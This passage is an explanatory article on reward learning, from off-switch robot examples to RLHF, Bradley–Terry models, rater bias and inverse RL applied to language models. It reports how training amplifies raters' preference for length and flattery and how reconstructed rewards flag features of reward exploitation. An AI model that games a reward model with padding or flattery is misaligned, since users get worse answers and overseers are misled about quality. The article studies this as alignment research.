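The two cautious rules also differ in whether the robot asks for help. In the off-switch example with β = 1, the plan is worth either 3 or −5. A robot that maximises its worst-case reward switches itself off, because even asking leaves a small chance that the person approves a bad plan. A robot that minimises its worst-case regret asks the person, because its regret is then at most 0.14, compared with up to 3 if it switches itself off and up to 5 if it acts at once. Zhou and Li's method, described earlier, also minimises worst-case regret.

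In Carey's example, maximising the worst-case reward would have prevented the disaster if the robot's candidate rewards had included both the correct one and the one with the reversed sign. The risky action can lose 50 under the correct reward, so the robot would have taken the safe one. Minimising worst-case regret would not have prevented the disaster, because the risky action's regret is at most 51, while the safe action's can reach 53 because the risky action is worth 54 under the reversed reward. However, the programmers didn't know the sign was reversed, and all of the faulty robot's candidate rewards had the reversed sign.

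## Do these assumptions matter for language models?

Developers of language models also infer a reward from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters choose between two answers to the same prompt. A reward model, typically a language model adapted to output a single score, learns to predict which answer they pick. The developers then train their language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

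### Comparing two answers is a Boltzmann choice

The standard likelihood for these comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes that research on reward learning most often models human feedback as Boltzmann-rational. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that the standard version also assumes all raters choose in the same way, so a single β covers every person and question.

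Some of the earlier problems disappear for language models. Many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem, so the likelihood contains no discount factor or transition dynamics to get wrong. Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, but that constant doesn't affect which answer is best.

As before, a wrong β changes the scale of the reward. This matters because training weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting away from the original model, π_ref. If the penalty has weight τ, the best policy is

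π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp( r(answer) / τ ).

Halving every reward therefore has the same effect as doubling τ, so developers who tune τ by its results can compensate for the scale of the rewards without knowing β. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the symbol β for the penalty weight τ.

Tuning τ doesn't help if β varies between raters. Suppose half the raters are careful, with β = 2, and the other half choose at random. Answer A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and C's is 3 higher than D's. The raters pick A over B 69% of the time and C over D 75% of the time, so a learner that assumes β = 1 infers differences of 0.8 and 1.1. The second inferred difference is only 1.4 times the first, when it should be three times as large.

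One remedy is to give each rater a separate β. Liu and colleagues object that the same rater may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets β vary with context and become negative for raters who tend to pick the worse answer. But reversing the sign of every β and every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, so the learner has to assume which raters are reliable.

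Anonymous data can also hide disagreement between raters. If 60% of labels favour answer A, every rater might pick A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always pick A and the rest always pick B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a class of methods covering most practical ones can't estimate this variation from anonymous labels. Pairs of labels from the same rater are enough to estimate it. If each rater judged the two answers twice, their two labels would match 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

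### When raters favour longer answers

Suppose raters have β = 1 and act as if every extra 100 words were worth 0.5, although the extra words have no value to them. If two answers are equally good and one is 100 words longer, they pick the longer one 62% of the time. A reward model fitted to many such comparisons assigns a reward of 0.5 to every extra 100 words. If padding adds 300 words to an answer, the model scores it above a concise answer whose true reward is 1 higher.

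Training can turn this slight habit into a strong one. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of two equally good answers that differ by 100 words. With τ = 1, the trained model gives the longer one 62% of the time, the same rate at which raters choose it. With τ = 0.1, the odds rise to exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148 to 1, and the model gives the longer one 99.3% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the answers raters choose tend to be longer and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew toward length.

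A reward model can also learn to favour length when raters don't care about it. Thorough answers are often long, so the model may assign reward to length instead of thoroughness, just as an earlier learner assigned it to the car park instead of the bakery. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by rewriting answers to make them longer while keeping their other features much the same. They did the same for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The preference models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's preferences but −0.12 with people's.

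Correcting for length is difficult because people sometimes want a long answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which an exaggerated answer is marked as the worse one. This reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but increased it slightly for lists and flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two other corrections that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded verbosity, while state-of-the-art models can overcorrect and penalise it.

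*One Bias After Another* uses maths questions, and its only standard is that extra words should never make a wrong answer beat a right one. That standard only works when the right answer is known. For an open question, the raters' comparisons alone don't show how much of their preference for length is a mistake, so the developer has to make a normative assumption.

### Adjusting β for each comparison

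*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, from May 2026, gives each comparison its own β according to how likely that comparison is to reflect a cognitive bias. In the Linda problem, for example, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about discrimination, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

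A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.4 on the larger of two datasets. These values give β = 0.998 when D = 0.2 and β = 0.002 when D = 0.6, so most comparisons count either almost fully or hardly at all.

The raters were simulated. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and the researchers usually added three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model gave the correct answer to 2,900 test questions from the larger dataset, which covers 29 kinds of bias.

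| Biased labels for each correct one | Fixed β = 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 42.4%, while guessing would give about 50%. When 75% of the labels favoured the biased answer, training with a fixed β made the model choose that answer almost always, the same amplification as in the length example. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did no better, as expected, because a constant β only rescales the reward. On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, adjusting β raised the score from about 10% to 49.2%, no better than guessing.

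The adjusted β no longer describes how a person chooses, because it depends on which answer they chose. Suppose the correct answer is better by 1, and β is 1 if the rater picks it and 0 if they pick the biased one. The formula then gives the two choices probabilities of 73% and 50%, which add up to more than 100%. β makes more sense as a weight on each piece of evidence, an interpretation the researchers also offer. When they made β depend only on whether the question invited bias, the score on the smaller dataset fell to 9.4%. If raters pick the biased answer three times in four, no positive β for that question can make the correct answer look better.

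The improvement therefore depends on how well the judge detects each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, adjusting β raised the score by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the score rose by at most one percentage point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct systematic errors on the larger dataset. All the baselines used fixed or random values of β, so the study doesn't show whether the raters' labels added anything to the judge's assessments.

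The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. They defend overruling people when the preference reflects a bias that psychologists have documented over many years. This defence is strongest for questions like the Linda problem, where the answer people choose is provably wrong.

### Learning a reward for every word

IRL can also work on text, with either people or language models as the demonstrators. This choice matters because nobody knows a person's true reward, but researchers can train a model on a known reward and then check whether IRL recovers it.

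*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) treats writing as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Its method, AVA, infers a reward for each step, whereas standard RLHF gives one reward for the whole answer.

The network outputs a Q-value for every possible next token, as well as a mean and standard deviation for the reward. Training does three things at once:

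- It makes the demonstrated tokens more probable under a Boltzmann policy.
- It keeps the reward distribution close to a standard bell curve, which serves as the prior.
- It pushes the reward towards Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), so that the rewards and Q-values agree.

When the data are comparisons, AVA also makes the rejected answers less probable.

People provided three sets of comparisons, and language models provided two sets of written answers. On the human comparisons, AVA's rewards agreed with the raters' choices 69.3% of the time on average, against 65.7% for Bradley–Terry. The benefit shrank when the rewards were used to train Llama-2-7B. On the helpfulness data, 97.2% of the comparisons between the two resulting models were ties. The experiments that removed parts of AVA are hard to interpret because two pairs of variants have identical scores, to two decimal places, on five of six tests.

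None of these results shows that AVA recovered what people want. If raters habitually favour longer responses, a reward model that also favours them will match the raters' choices more often. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) also uses Bayesian IRL, but to audit a language model's objectives. It treats a wide posterior as a warning that many different rewards fit the behaviour.

### Recovering a reward that researchers already know

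In *IR³* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues tested reward recovery with a language model as the demonstrator. They used RLHF to train Llama-2-7B on five existing reward models in turn, then tried to reconstruct each reward from the model's answers. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) had already extracted rewards from RLHF-trained models, and listed non-identifiability among the main difficulties.

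The reconstruction uses the formula for the best policy. If training makes an answer more likely than it was in the original model, the answer probably has a high reward. For each prompt, a network is given one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to score the trained model's answer highest. Beigi and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant for each prompt, but their proof sets τ to 1, and the reward's scale is unknown when τ is unknown.

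The reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards. Beigi and colleagues also trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards, because a reward can be accurate on average and still be wrong where it most affects training. Suppose a reward ranks 100 answers correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Its rank correlation with the true ranking is 0.94, but a policy that maximises it always gives the worst answer.

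The table compares policies by their true reward and by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of the RLHF-trained model.

| Policy | True reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the trained model's answers | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO on the two models' answers | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| RLHF-trained model | 4.55 | 50% |

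The reconstructed reward reproduced about 94% of the improvement from RLHF. DPO did slightly better without producing a separate reward. As with the swapped reward in the shop example, matching the behaviour doesn't prove that the method fully recovered the reward.

This is good evidence that the algorithm works when its behavioural model is roughly right. The demonstrator's training approximates the formula that the method assumes, but people's choices need not follow it. The target is also the reward model, including its faults, so if the reward model scores longer responses higher, a perfect reconstruction will too.

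Beigi and colleagues look for such faults by splitting the reconstructed reward into features and flagging those with unusually large contributions on known examples of exploitation. In a test of length bias, they found 22 such features, including restatement and unnecessary caveats. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples, so an auditor must already know what kind of fault to look for.

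### An agent that walks into walls it can see

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applied IRL to demonstrations by gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid. The researchers knew the best actions for this task, but nobody knows what reward, if any, would describe the model's own choices.

Their learner calculates a value for each state from the model's internal activations. It assumes that the agent makes Boltzmann choices with β = 1, based on the value of the state each action leads to. Separate classifiers use the activations to estimate where the agent believes it is. The belief–action gap is the inferred value that the agent loses by not taking the best action given that belief.

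Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned in text. The estimated beliefs became less certain after reasoning, with entropy rising from 1.49 to 2.09. From these results, Okcu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

They repeated the analysis with several values of β and got the same pattern each time. This is weak support, because the pattern could hardly have changed. Only a regularisation penalty limits how the learner can rescale its values, so halving β roughly doubles both gaps, and the entropy doesn't depend on β.

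A more demanding check would let β differ before and after reasoning. If the agent's true β fell by a factor of more than 1.7 after reasoning, correcting for this would reverse the change in the gap. But it seems more likely that β rose, since the model's choices became more decisive as it reasoned.

A bigger concern is that the behavioural model fits poorly. It correctly predicted 29.2% of actions in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. In a separate experiment with four rooms, the same kind of learner reached 96.0% accuracy when the researchers trained and tested it on optimal actions instead of the agent's own. The activations therefore contained enough information to choose well, but the agent's choices did not closely follow that information.

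In three cases, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. A learner that assumes the agent acts on what it knows must attribute this to noise or to a preference for hitting walls. The agent's choices also depended on the wording of its reasoning. When the researchers added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct, it switched every time if its eventual action had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or more. The grid had not changed, so a fixed reward for each state can't explain the switch.
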